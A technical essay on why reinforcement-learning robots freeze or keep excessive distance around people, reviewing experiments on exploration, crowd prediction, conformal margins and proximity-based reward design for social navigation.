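The closest match in reinforcement learning is an experiment in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). An agent had to reach a goal by one of two paths through a grid, while keeping a separately measured cost below 5 even in bad cases. The short path usually cost 2, but it cost 20 when an unseen guard was present. The long path always cost 4, so the agent should have taken it. A standard risk-averse algorithm learned the long path in six of ten training runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in only three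 of ten when it was 10%. McCarthy and colleagues describe such agents as getting stuck and taking neither path. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost, which discouraged it from exploring that path.

An excessive penalty cannot explain this failure, because the long path stayed within the limit and earned more reward than never arriving. McCarthy and colleagues then changed only how the agent explored, so that it chose exploratory actions using favourable estimates of the reward and the cost wherever the agent was uncertain. The success rates rose to 100% and 80%, which supports their explanation, although the agent was a point moving through a maze with no visible people.

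Pessimism does not always have this effect. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate the chance of failure. Before each step, their robot drew actions from its policy until it found one that the critic rated safe enough. This reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods, and task performance stayed competitive. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also found its method robust to greater pessimism, though it performed better with less. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds that overestimating cost can be useful where the danger is real, because it keeps the robot from exploring there.

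A learned aversion may also fade. Lipton and colleagues found that ordinary value networks kept repeating catastrophes they had learned to avoid. Once the policy stayed out of danger, new experience gradually replaced the old accidents in the training data, and the network lost what it had learned from them. A robot that keeps away from people could lose its aversion in the same way and start hitting them again. The hot stove effect is a risk mainly when training stops, or exploration becomes rare, before the aversion fades.

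### Settling on standing still

A clumsy robot may also settle on standing still before it has had enough practice to cross a crowd safely. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, includes a small example of a learner that settles too early. Its agent could end a run by falling into a nearby pit for a reward of 5 or by reaching a more distant goal. The agent ended up in the pit in all ten training runs, although heading for the goal was worth 6.38 from the start by exact calculation and heading for the pit only about 4. The agent had found the pit first and rarely got far enough to learn about the goal.

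In *Socially Integrated Navigation*, Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to cross a circle with seven people, starting each training run from random behaviour. The robot gained 4 points of reward for arriving and lost 4 for a collision or for running out of time. In one version it also lost a little reward at each step for driving faster or slower than a reference speed. With this speed term, the robot learned the task in all 15 training runs, needing about 2 million steps. Without it, the robot learned the task in only 1 of 15 runs, although each could last up to 10 million steps.

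Discounting may be one reason. Suppose a run times out after 30 seconds, and a robot that cannot yet avoid people hits someone five seconds after setting off at one metre per second. With Flögel and colleagues' discount factor, the timeout is worth −0.9 at the start of the run and the collision −3.1. If we ignore the reward's other terms, the robot scores better by standing still. But if the reference speed is also one metre per second, the speed term lowers the score for standing still for 30 seconds by about another 4. Driving into the crowd then scores better, and it gives the robot the practice it needs.

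That explanation is plausible but unproven. Flögel and colleagues report only that the other 14 policies could not solve the task, so those robots may have stood still, driven in circles or kept colliding. The speed term may also have helped simply by giving the robot more feedback. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) explains that a learner whose only reward is at the goal explores at random until it gets there by accident. A small penalty for every step steers it away from actions it has already tried, which would help a robot just as much in a room without people.

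Other robots have learned to cross crowds without a speed term. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trained a policy from scratch with a reward of 5 for arriving and a penalty of 5 for a collision, and the policy timed out in only 1.8% of runs. It also earned 0.5 for every metre of progress, so ten metres were worth as much as arriving. In Flögel and colleagues' reward, 40 metres were worth as much as arriving, so the reward for progress may have been too small to draw the robot into the crowd. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) rewards progress even more heavily. Its collision penalty is 20, twice the reward for arriving, but the robot earns 20 for every five metres of progress.

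An extra reward may speed up learning without changing what the robot learns. *HiCrowd* (2026) rewarded a robot for following the flow of a crowd. Without that reward, the robot took longer to train but still learned to follow the flow, because this was a good way to get through.

Waiting can also earn the most reward. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its task reward only at the end of each run but was penalised for effort throughout, and more heavily while walking. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target, so a person who watched only the first half of the run might have thought it was afraid of something.

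### How direct the evidence is

None of these experiments shows the whole process in one robot. The evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from mazes, games and robots with nobody nearby. To demonstrate the process directly, researchers would have to train a robot with a collision penalty, then show that it avoids harmless people but approaches objects in the same positions. They would also have to rule out a high penalty and a bad forecast as causes of the avoidance.

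The clearest measurements of freezing near people suggest that it comes from missing information rather than aversion. *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared policies with different inputs in a simulated scene designed to make robots freeze. When the obstruction was between 1 and 1.5 metres away, a robot with only a depth camera froze in 53% of cases. Adding a laser scanner reduced this to 33%, and adding predictions of where pedestrians would move next reduced it to 5%. A general aversion to people should not weaken this much just because the robot has better predictions. All the robots froze every time the obstruction was less than a metre away, which may reflect an aversion or a lack of room to turn.

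There is also some evidence that trained networks can tell people apart. Flögel and colleagues gave each simulated person a personal space that the robot could not observe directly. Their robot learned to keep farther from people with a large personal space than from people with none, based on three seconds of movement.

A larger penalty doesn't necessarily make a robot avoid harmless encounters either. In Hao's experiment, it seldom made the arm stay much farther from the pillars. But the pillars didn't move, so the arm had no dangerous encounters from which to generalize to harmless ones.

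Over-generalized avoidance is therefore plausible, but an engineer should not assume it whenever a robot keeps its distance from people. It is most likely in a robot with crude inputs, few safe encounters in its training data and little exploration after its early collisions.

### Training robots to tell danger from presence

The most important remedy is to give the robot an input that distinguishes a dangerous situation from one where a person is simply nearby. Without one, the robot can only approach everyone or avoid everyone. For pedestrians, velocity and recent movements help. For a handover, the robot may also need to detect whether the person is facing it and holding out a hand.

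The training data must then include harmless encounters in which these inputs matter. A simulated hospital could include people asleep in chairs, talking in a doorway or waiting for a delivery, as well as nurses hurrying past. These encounters should stay in the data throughout training, since networks forget what they are no longer trained on. A designer who oversamples accidents so that the robot remembers them also needs to correct its risk estimates for the true frequency of accidents.

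Closely matched examples may teach the difference between safe and unsafe actions more efficiently. Lee and colleagues returned their simulated household agent to the step that had caused a safety violation, had it produce a safer action, and trained it to prefer that action. The share of tasks with unfamiliar objects that it completed safely rose from 4.8% to 46.9%. For an arm that hands objects to patients, a matched pair might show the same patient and cup, with the arm moving gently in one example and too fast in the other. The arm could then learn to slow down instead of staying away from the patient.

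Some tasks should require the robot to approach people. If it can earn its full reward by going around everyone, it has little reason to approach people again after a bad first experience. A reward for completed handovers gives it that reason, as Pepper's reward for handshakes did. Optimistic exploration serves the same purpose, but McCarthy and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee safety during training, so it belongs in simulation or on a robot too slow and light to hurt anyone. Denrell and March point out that a learner protected against giving up too soon will also persist longer with options that are bad.

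Raising the penalty gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggest, can keep a clumsy robot practising. By the break-even rule, a designer who wants a final penalty of 10 times the reward should wait until fewer than 9% of attempts end in a collision before applying it in full. A fixed timetable is riskier, because a robot that learns more slowly than expected may stop trying partway through. Lipton and colleagues phased in their fear penalty in every experiment and found that this made training more stable when the penalty was large.

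Designers can also introduce people gradually during training. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues trained their robot first in an empty world, then among static obstacles, with a few pedestrians, and in a dense crowd. The robot learned to reach its goal before it encountered pedestrians, so it was less likely to learn to stay still to avoid collisions.

Demonstrations can have the same benefit, since a robot that starts by imitating a competent driver has fewer early collisions. Flögel and colleagues chose the speed term partly to avoid using demonstrations, because the robot also copies the expert's habits. If the expert always gives people two metres of room, the robot may never learn that one metre is enough. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, starting from imitation led to slightly worse performance than training from scratch. Demonstrations are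 probably most useful when a robot would otherwise learn to stand still, provided that the demonstrators sometimes come close to other people.

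## Predicting people who also make room for the robot

A robot with a sensible penalty and no general aversion to people will still stop if it overestimates the chance of a collision. If its break-even risk is 10%, for example, it will stay out of a gap between two nurses when it forecasts a 40% risk of collision, even if the true risk is 2%.

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this fault in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem. When a planner forecasts each person's path separately, it finds no route it rates as safe through a dense enough crowd, so the robot halts or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. Trautman argues that this happens because the forecasts leave out how people respond to the robot, and that it would freeze even if the forecasts were perfect. Many researchers instead blamed the uncertainty in the forecasts.

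### How a forecast fills a corridor

The simplest forecast assumes that people keep walking at their current velocity. The robot measures that velocity imperfectly and people change it, so the forecast becomes less certain further into the future. If the error in someone's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres per second, the standard deviation of the error in their sideways position is 0.25 metres after one second and 0.75 metres after three. A band that contains the person 95% of the time extends about two standard deviations to each side, so each side widens by about half a metre for every second of forecast.

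Suppose someone is walking down the middle of a corridor three metres wide towards a robot, and both have a radius of 0.3 metres. The robot's centre must stay 0.3 metres from the wall and 0.6 metres from the person's centre. That leaves it a strip 0.6 metres wide on either side, and the widening band closes both strips after 1.2 seconds. If the two start six metres apart and each moves at one metre per second, they meet after three seconds, when the band reaches from wall to wall. The robot finds no safe way past, even though the person will probably walk straight on and leave room on both sides.

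Forecasts can widen faster than this. In the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, each step of prediction adds uncertainty to allow for changes of speed, and only a new measurement reduces it. To avoid this growth, some planners hold the uncertainty at the level of measurement error, because the robot will measure and replan within a fraction of a second. With the band fixed at 0.2 metres, the robot in the corridor still has a strip of 0.4 metres free on each side and drives past. Trautman accepts that this works in a sparse crowd.

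### Why perfect forecasts do not cure it

A robot with a radius of 0.3 metres needs 0.6 metres between its centre and the centre of each person it passes, so it can only pass between two people whose centres are at least 1.2 metres apart. If three people are walking abreast with their centres one metre apart, both gaps are too narrow. Predicting their paths exactly doesn't help if the prediction assumes they won't react to the robot. But two neighbours could open a wide enough gap by each moving 10 centimetres away from the other, as people usually do when someone comes the other way.

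Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) define the freezing robot problem with the same geometry in *Frozone*. A planner that must keep a distance Ω from everyone freezes when people stand less than 2Ω apart and the robot has come within Ω of them. With Ω at 0.6 metres, the critical spacing is again 1.2 metres.

Trautman generalises the point with a short proof. It assumes a planner that knows every person's future path and minimises the length of its own path plus penalties for collisions. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths cover more of the floor, and the lowest total the planner can achieve grows without limit. A real forecast is uncertain, which spreads each person over more of the floor and can only make this total higher.

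The proof assumes that nobody's path depends on what the robot does, and Trautman's remedy is to drop that assumption. Video taken from above a doorway at the university ETH Zurich supports this change. In one scene, pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder spread apart to let someone through from the opposite direction. Trautman gave two planners the start and goal of each of ten people who had walked through that crowd. The planner that forecast each person separately took paths about 6% longer than the pedestrians' own, usually because it went around the outside of the crowd. The planner that expected people to make room took paths about 2% shorter than theirs.

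### Forecasting the robot and the people together

That second planner uses joint prediction, a forecast of robot and people together in which each may make room for the other. Trautman calls the model *interacting Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, which gives smooth paths near the expected one a high probability and paths far from it a low one. The model has one for each person and one for the robot, whose likely paths lead to its goal. It multiplies them together and then multiplies the result by a term, ψ (psi), that lowers the probability of combinations in which two paths come too close:

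p(f₀, f₁, …, fₙ) = ψ(f₀, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f₀) · p(f₁) · … · p(fₙ) / Z

Here f₀ is a path for the robot, f₁ to fₙ are paths for the n people, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The term ψ is a product with one factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how close is too close, and α sets how strongly the model discourages closeness. With α at 0.99 and h at half a metre, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 at half a metre, 0.87 at one metre and 0.99 at one and a half.

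Suppose a couple is walking towards the robot, too close together for it to pass between them. The separate forecast gives an 80% chance that they keep their spacing and a 20% chance that they open a gap. The robot's own distribution gives 90% to the direct route between them and 10% to the longer route around them. The collision term is 0.01 if the robot would hit them and 1 otherwise.

| Robot | Couple | Separate forecasts multiplied | With the collision term | Joint probability |
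|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes between | Keeps spacing | 0.72 | 0.0072 | 2.5% |
| Goes between | Opens a gap | 0.18 | 0.18 | 62.7% |
| Goes round | Keeps spacing | 0.08 | 0.08 | 27.9% |
| Goes round | Opens a gap | 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.0% |

The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation. In this example, it heads between the couple, predicting that they will move apart. The noncooperative planner in Trautman's experiments fixes each person's most likely path before it chooses the robot's path. It would treat the couple's spacing as fixed, which gives a score of 0.009 for going between them and 0.1 for going round, so it would go round.

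The joint model has the troubling feature of treating the robot's own preference as evidence about what other people will do, even if they haven't seen the robot. The probability that the couple opens a gap has risen from 20% to about 70%, partly because the robot prefers that route. If it had no preference between the routes, the most probable combination would have the robot going round. Trautman replies that observations eventually outweigh the preference. If the couple holds its line as the robot approaches, the forecast changes and the robot goes round. That is a fair answer for a slow robot that replans ten times a second, but a fast or heavy one may correct its forecast too late.

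Trautman also considered and rejected a model in which people respond to whatever path the robot chooses. A robot using this model would assume that it could control the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

### Lunchtime in the Caltech dining hall

Trautman tested joint prediction at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), in a dining hall where people crossed in all directions between the buffet, the pizza station and the soda fountain. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to travel six metres through the middle of the hall while ceiling cameras tracked the diners. Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe.

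The study comprised 488 runs. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, and a planner with joint prediction was unsafe in 28% of its 89 runs. A version that also considered several possible destinations for each person was unsafe in 19% of its 108 runs. Six people steered the robot by remote control in a total of 85 runs and never needed an emergency stop. Their success shows that the robot could physically get through these crowds, which matters for judging whether a planner was too cautious.

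*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2013), the conference paper on the study, reports that the best planner performed comparably with the human operators at densities near one person per square metre, but the comparison is of travel time in completed runs. All five of that planner's attempts in the two most crowded groups of runs were unsafe, and every autonomous planner scored for safety failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre.

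In the same paper, the noncooperative planner's unsafe rate was more than three times the best planner's. Part of this gap arose because the noncooperative planner made more of its runs in dense crowds. If its unsafe rate at each density had matched the best planner's, it would have had about 40 unsafe runs instead of 80. By that rough correction, joint prediction still halves the number of unsafe runs. Trautman judged every emergency stop, including those of the planner under development, so the results may also be biased.

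When the noncooperative robot failed, it tended to hit a wall and seldom stood still. It predicted that nobody would make room, so it crept along the edge of the area, where its steering was too imprecise to keep it off the walls. Its excessive caution towards people put it in a more dangerous place. In an open space, the same planner might have taken long detours instead.

A simpler, reactive planner did freeze. It drove in a straight line, looked half a second ahead, and chose the highest speed with a collision probability below 30%. In a dense crowd it hardly moved until people had left, and it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. Joint prediction may not explain the whole difference between this robot and the cooperative ones. When blocked, the robot with the best planner kept turning on the spot to look for a route, while the reactive robot stopped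 completely. Trautman observes that people find a motionless robot hard to interpret, since it could be waiting for them or switched off. Some diners may have made room for the turning robot because they could tell it was trying to go somewhere.

### Steering away before the gap closes

Some designers try to reduce freezing without assuming that people will cooperate. Frozone is a layer that corrects another controller's output while the robot drives. It tracks pedestrians with a depth camera and picks out those whose movement will bring them closer to the robot. It then predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. If the robot is heading into that zone and is too close to someone, Frozone turns it by the smaller of two angles. One takes the robot just outside the zone, and the other points it at the nearest person's current position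 so that it passes behind them.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues tested this in simulation with a pedestrian who walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. Three other controllers froze in every trial when the pedestrian started three metres away, and in 81% to 100% of trials from four metres. Frozone never froze at either distance. One of the other controllers, DenseCAvoid, had frozen in only 5% of cases in one condition of its own test, so a freezing rate is hard to interpret without a description of the scene. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in 60% of attempts with Frozone, compared with 40% for the best alternative.

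Frozone acts while the robot still has somewhere else to go. However, it can make the robot take an unnecessary detour instead of stopping, because the convex shape includes any open ground between people. Three pedestrians several metres apart would close off the whole triangle between them. Above one person per square metre, Frozone returns control to the underlying learned controller. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cannot completely avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

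### Error bands that depend on the robot's plan

Even a good forecast needs a margin for error, but if the margin is too wide, the forecasts fill the corridor again and leave the robot no path. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin from the forecaster's record. The designer collects past forecasts, measures how far each one missed, and sorts the misses by size. With 100 misses and a target of 95%, the margin is the 96th smallest miss. If that is 0.4 metres, a new forecast will be within 0.4 metres of the truth at least 95% of the time. This holds for any forecaster, provided that the new situation resembles those in the record.

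A robot moving among people can break that condition, because people walk differently when it is there. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore recalculate the margin for each plan. Their robot first makes a plan with no margin. It then simulates people reacting to that plan, measures how far off the forecasts are in the simulation, and plans again with the resulting margins. It can repeat this cycle several times before it moves.

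In 100 simulated trials with ten people, these margins contained people's actual movements 93% of the time, compared with 85% for fixed margins calculated from simulations without a robot. The better coverage made little difference to navigation. The robot reached its goal in 98% of trials with the new margins, taking 11.1 seconds, and in 99% with the fixed ones, taking 11.4 seconds. Huang and colleagues used the same pedestrian model, ORCA, to calculate the margins and to run the test, so the simulated people matched the robot's predictions more closely than real people would.

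Higher coverage can also make a robot more cautious. Another method in the comparison widened everyone's margin whenever the forecast for any one person missed. In a version of the test where the robot replanned after every step, this method covered 96% of movements, but the robot took 13.0 seconds to arrive, compared with 11.3 seconds with the plan-dependent margins. Huang and colleagues attribute the robot's overly conservative detours to the large margins.

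A margin that depends on the robot's plan does not by itself account for people making room. The margin grows when people depart from the forecast, whether they step into the robot's way or out of it. The planner must then stay further from a person's predicted position, even if that person has moved aside. A robot in this system can pass between two people only if their predicted centres are at least 1.6 metres plus twice the margin apart. Conformal prediction can estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be, but the forecast itself still has to include people's cooperation.

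Large margins can leave a planner with no permissible path. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by planning in two stages. The planner first penalises entering a margin but doesn't forbid it, so it always produces a path. A separate check then tests whether that path stays outside every margin. If it doesn't, the robot looks for a safe alternative among simple manoeuvres such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none passes, it brakes and records that no safe option was available. An engineer with a stationary robot can use that record to identify the stops that the margins caused.

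Their margins grow or shrink during the run according to how far people have recently strayed from the forecasts, and do not depend on the robot's plan. The calculation combines everyone's errors into one number and applies it in full to each person. If the forecasts for nine people are each wrong by 0.2 metres, the combined error is 0.6 metres, and a margin that covers it adds 0.6 metres around each person. The robot therefore becomes more cautious as the crowd grows, even if its forecast for each person is as good as before.

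### Simulated people who ignore the robot or yield to it

A learned policy reflects how people behaved in its training simulation, even if it never explicitly predicts their movements. If the simulated people never react to the robot, it learns to do all the avoiding, and if they yield too readily, it learns to push through.

In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of policy, which limits how far the robot enters zones around people, in one crowd that could not see the robot and in another that avoided it. They then tested each policy in both crowds. The policies trained among people who ignored the robot collided in 2.93% of runs in that crowd and 0.08% when people reacted, so the caution they had learned carried over to the easier crowd. The policies trained among people who reacted relied on them to make room, and collided in 0.93% of runs in their own crowd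 but 49.52% when people ignored the robot.

The robot that did all the avoiding did not freeze more often. Among people who reacted, it reached its goal in 99.92% of runs, so almost none timed out. It may still have taken longer routes than it needed, which the comparison would not show because it covers only successes and collisions.

These results favour training a robot to expect no help from people, which seems to conflict with Trautman's results, which favour a planner that counts on it. Crowd density probably explains much of the difference. Yao and colleagues put 20 people in a square 12 metres on each side, or 0.14 people per square metre. At that density a robot can usually find a way round people, so it loses little by expecting no cooperation. The noncooperative planner in the dining hall became unsafe in more than half its runs at about 0.3 people per square metre, and in more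 than 80% at 0.55. A policy trained among people who ignore it is a sensible default for a quiet ward, but it may not cope with the crowding at a shift change.

### Learned policies in recorded crowds

Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, tested planners on one of the busiest parts of the ETH recording. They removed one pedestrian at a time and gave the robot that person's start and goal, so there was always at least one way through. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 0.21 metres of someone, the closest any two people in the recording had passed.

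SARL, which had never collided in Chen and colleagues' simulations, was unsafe in 17% of 181 runs of about ten metres and in 25% of 61 longer runs. Its paths were slightly shorter than the pedestrians' own, so it had not become overcautious. Trautman and Patel attribute its lack of collisions in simulation to simulated people who gave way too easily. One of their own planners, which searched for the best joint path by random sampling, had no collisions in another simulator but was also unsafe in 17% of the recorded runs.

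They then retrained SARL in different simulated crowds, and do not report changing its reward. With 15 people in a three-by-ten-metre corridor, it learned to freeze or make huge detours. Its path was more than 25% longer than the pedestrian's in 71% of runs, and nearly 24 times as long in the worst. With five people in the same corridor, it was unsafe in 21% of runs. None of the new crowds produced a better policy than the original. Changing the simulated crowd was enough to make the robot freeze, but an engineer who saw only the frozen robot might have lowered the collision penalty. The experiment does not show whether that robot had learned to predict people poorly or had settled on avoiding them before it had enough practice.

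The sampling planner shows that a joint model is not enough if the robot cannot find the cooperative combinations in it. The planner drew 100,000 random combinations of paths and chose the best, yet 62% of its paths were more than 25% longer than the pedestrian's. If each of five people has a 10% chance of stepping aside, all five step aside in only one random combination in 100,000. Trautman and Patel's main planner instead started from the likeliest paths and bent them away from one another step by step. It was unsafe in 5% of the shorter runs and took such long paths in only 1%.

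That planner treats a wider forecast of a person's path as a sign that the person is more willing to change course. A wide forecast therefore leads the robot to plan a path that relies on the person making room, whereas it would block the robot if people's paths were forecast separately from its own. Neither interpretation is safe when the forecast is wide only because the camera has lost sight of the person's legs. Trautman and Patel concede that their measure of willingness is crude.

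They also warn that recorded people cannot respond to the robot. A robot that relies on people making room for it will look worse in such a test than among real pedestrians, and it may appear to be on a collision course with people who would have stepped around it. They regard the test as a way to rule planners out rather than to show that one will work.

Training with a mixed crowd seems the best compromise. Some simulated people should ignore the robot, as a visitor reading a phone might, some should make room, and some should take advantage of a robot that always gives way. If the policy receives people's recent movements as input, it can learn to wait for the visitor with the phone and keep going when a porter has begun to step aside.

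## Choosing what to count as a cost near people

A robot that predicts a crowd's movements well will still keep its distance if its reward penalizes any proximity to people. According to the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, every study it covers penalizes the robot for coming uncomfortably close as well as for collisions. The designer has to define "uncomfortably close" as a number, and some obvious choices also penalize behaviour that endangers nobody.

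A cost that depends only on distance is the same however fast a robot and a person are approaching each other. If they are one metre apart and the gap is closing at 0.1 metres per second, as when a cart edges up to a bed, they will touch in 10 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, as when a nurse hurries round a corner, they will touch in 0.67 seconds.

Moving the threshold does not solve this. The proximity penalty in Chen and colleagues' reward starts at 20 centimetres, which leaves 0.13 seconds before contact at the higher speed and two seconds at the lower. To get two seconds' warning of the hurrying nurse, the designer would have to start the penalty at three metres, and the robot would then lose reward for being near almost anyone in a hospital corridor.

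The table compares the usual alternatives. Here d is the gap between the robot and the person, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, and k is a weight the designer chooses.

| Signal | Cost | What it rightly penalizes | Harmless behaviour it also penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A fixed penalty when d = 0 | Every collision | A handshake, or a patient taking hold of the arm |
| Distance | k(D − d) when d is below a threshold D | Brushing past someone | Standing beside someone in a lift |
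| Closing speed | kv when v is above zero | Rushing at someone | Driving towards someone ten metres away |
| Time to collision | k(T − d/v) when d/v is below a threshold T | A fast approach, while there is still time to brake | Pulling up at a bedside, if the robot brakes late but safely |
| Entry into a predicted path | k(M − g) when g, the smallest gap forecast over the next few seconds, is below a margin M | Cutting across someone's path | Heading for a gap that someone is about to open |
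| Force or energy at contact | kF for a force F, or k × ½mv² for a moving mass m | A hard blow (and, with force, a squeeze) | A patient leaning on the robot for support |

Penalizing closing speed alone works poorly, because a robot could follow five centimetres behind someone without penalty. Time to collision and predicted paths come closest to measuring danger among walking people, but both depend on a forecast, so a small penalty for being close is still useful in case the forecast is wrong.

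### Adding people's motion to the cost

Xie and Dames (2023) object in *DRL-VO* that a distance penalty ignores how people behave in crowds, where they follow one another closely but leave more room for someone coming the other way. Their simulated robot gained 20 for reaching its goal, lost 20 for a collision, and received a distance penalty within 1.2 metres of any obstacle. They added a reward for heading in a safe direction, calculated from *velocity obstacles*, the velocities that would lead to a collision if the other party kept its current speed and direction.

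Each pedestrian blocks a cone of directions for the robot's motion relative to that person. The half-width of the cone, β, follows from

sin β = (radius of robot + radius of person) / distance between their centres.

If both have a radius of 0.3 metres, β is about 12 degrees at three metres and 37 degrees at one metre. The program samples headings, discards those inside anyone's cone, and picks the remaining one closest to the goal's direction. The robot earns up to 0.31 per step for facing that way and loses reward if it is more than 30 degrees off. A person who is ahead of the robot and walking faster than it blocks no headings, however close they are, so the robot can follow them without losing this reward.

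Xie and Dames trained the same policy with and without the heading reward, which accounts for pedestrians' motion, in a simulated lobby with 34 pedestrians. They then sent each version on 100 trips at several crowd sizes. With five pedestrians, the heading reward raised the share of collision-free trips from 84% to 94%. With 55, the share rose from 60% to 79%, and the average trip time fell from 13.4 to 11.8 seconds because the robot took a shorter path at the same speed.

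The robot without the heading reward did not freeze either. About 90% of its speed commands were near its maximum, so a distance penalty does not by itself make a robot stop. The penalty here was small, at 0.04 per step for an obstacle one metre away. Another research group's policy, which Xie and Dames tested without retraining it, did stop and wait. With 55 pedestrians its trips took 26.9 seconds on average, and in two of the simulated buildings it could not reach its goals among 35 pedestrians. In two more open buildings, though, it had the highest success rate of any policy tested. Xie and Dames attribute its freezing to a distance-only penalty and to laser data that did not separate people from furniture. Neither explanation is sufficient, because their own robot kept moving with a distance-only penalty when it had no heading reward, and another policy from the group whose robot froze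 kept moving while also relying on laser data.

The heading reward does not depend on speed, so a robot also earns it by standing still and facing the right way. When cones cover every direction, as they can in a very dense crowd, the program finds no safe heading. The robot then loses 0.63 per step whatever it does, so the penalty does not help it choose between waiting and moving.

### Time to collision and comfort

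Most people who walk towards a robot will not collide with it, so Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, use a projected time to collision, which is defined even when the two paths never meet. It is the current distance divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. For someone who will pass at a sideways distance b with relative speed v, it falls to a minimum of 2b/v before rising again. A person passing one metre to the side at a relative speed of 2.7 metres per second therefore appears to come within 0.74 seconds of a collision. A two-second threshold would penalize an ordinary pass in a corridor.

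Jafari and colleagues had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rate each pass from 1 to 5. One controller used the standard social force model, and another made the force depend on projected time to collision. In other trials, an operator steered the robot at a fixed 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second, although the volunteers believed it was driving itself.

The operators passed at nearly the same distance at both speeds, 0.95 and 1.02 metres on average, so a distance cost would have scored these passes almost identically. But the smallest projected time to collision was 0.71 seconds at the lower speed and 0.53 at the higher. If the volunteers walked at about 1.3 metres per second, the 2b/v rule predicts 0.70 and 0.50.

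The time-based controller earned a median comfort rating of 4, compared with 3 for the standard one. It also drove more slowly and passed farther away, at 0.99 metres instead of 0.73, so the higher rating may not be due only to its use of time to collision. The volunteers were even more comfortable when the operator drove the robot at 1.4 metres per second, although it was then faster than the time-based robot and had a shorter time to collision. They rated its movement as smoother, which Jafari and colleagues think explains the preference. A robot that keeps braking and swerving to reduce a proximity cost could therefore make people less comfortable than one that holds a steady course. The volunteers were 26 years old on average and mostly trusted robots, so frail patients might feel differently.

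### Rewards built from personal distances

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, start from the anthropologist Edward Hall's account of the distances people keep from one another. They surround each simulated person with a field of cost, made of four overlapping bell curves centred at 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 metres. The innermost curve has a weight of 0.5 and the outermost 0.05. Everyone has the same field, whereas Flögel and colleagues varied personal space from person to person. The program averages the field around the robot into a single number, C, and gives a reward at each step of

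−15 × (C now − C one step ago).

The robot loses reward as it approaches people and regains it as it leaves them. If C rises by 0.1 when the robot draws level with someone, it loses 1.5. If C falls again 20 steps later, it regains 1.5, which discounting at 0.99 per step reduces to 1.23. The net loss is 0.27, compared with a reward of 10 for arriving. Lingering makes the loss slightly larger because the robot regains the reward later. The scheme therefore works like a mild distance penalty, but it gives the robot feedback on every movement.

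Soualhi and colleagues compared this reward with three alternatives: no social term, the distance term from L2B, and a term that penalizes high closing speeds. They trained two kinds of network three times with each reward and tested them among 15 people in a circle crossing and a corridor. The personal-space reward had the highest success rate in all four combinations of network and scene, but only by one to three percentage points. It more clearly helped the robot keep its distance from people. In successful runs, the robot spent 5% to 9% of its time within 45 centimetres of someone, compared with 10% to 13% without a social term. Trips took half a second to two seconds longer, and timeouts stayed at 3% or below.

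Results with the closing-speed term depended on the network. In the corridor, one network trained with it reached the goal in 77% of runs and the other in 59%, the lowest of the eight results in that scene.

Soualhi and colleagues also varied the weight of 15. With heavier weights, the robot kept farther from people, but it reached its goal less often and began to avoid narrow gaps it could have used. The collision penalty was the same throughout, so a proximity cost can produce overcautious avoidance even when the collision penalty is reasonable.

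Robots spent more time close to people when each field was stretched in the direction the person was walking, even though this shape reflects that stepping in front of someone is worse than passing behind. One network spent 11.7% of its time within 45 centimetres of people with stretched fields, compared with 6.6% with round ones. For the other network, the figures were 13.8% and 9.2%. Soualhi and colleagues suggest that the cost changed too abruptly whenever people turned. Their robots also detected only people's positions, not their velocities, which may have made a direction-dependent cost harder to learn from.

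### Joining a flow, and asking people to move

In *RANGER*, Pang, Xia and colleagues (2026) go further and reward some kinds of closeness. They trained a camera-guided robot to avoid collisions, yield, merge with a stream of walkers and pass around groups. When merging, the robot gains reward for being near people walking the same way (weight 3) and loses reward for being near oncoming people (weight 2). It also gains reward for following a reference path that joins the stream while keeping 1.2 metres of headway (weight 10). A plain distance cost would penalize the robot for every second it spent in that stream.

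The reward for yielding also penalizes needless waiting. The robot loses reward if it moves while someone crosses in front of it, or if it fails to speed up once that person has gone.

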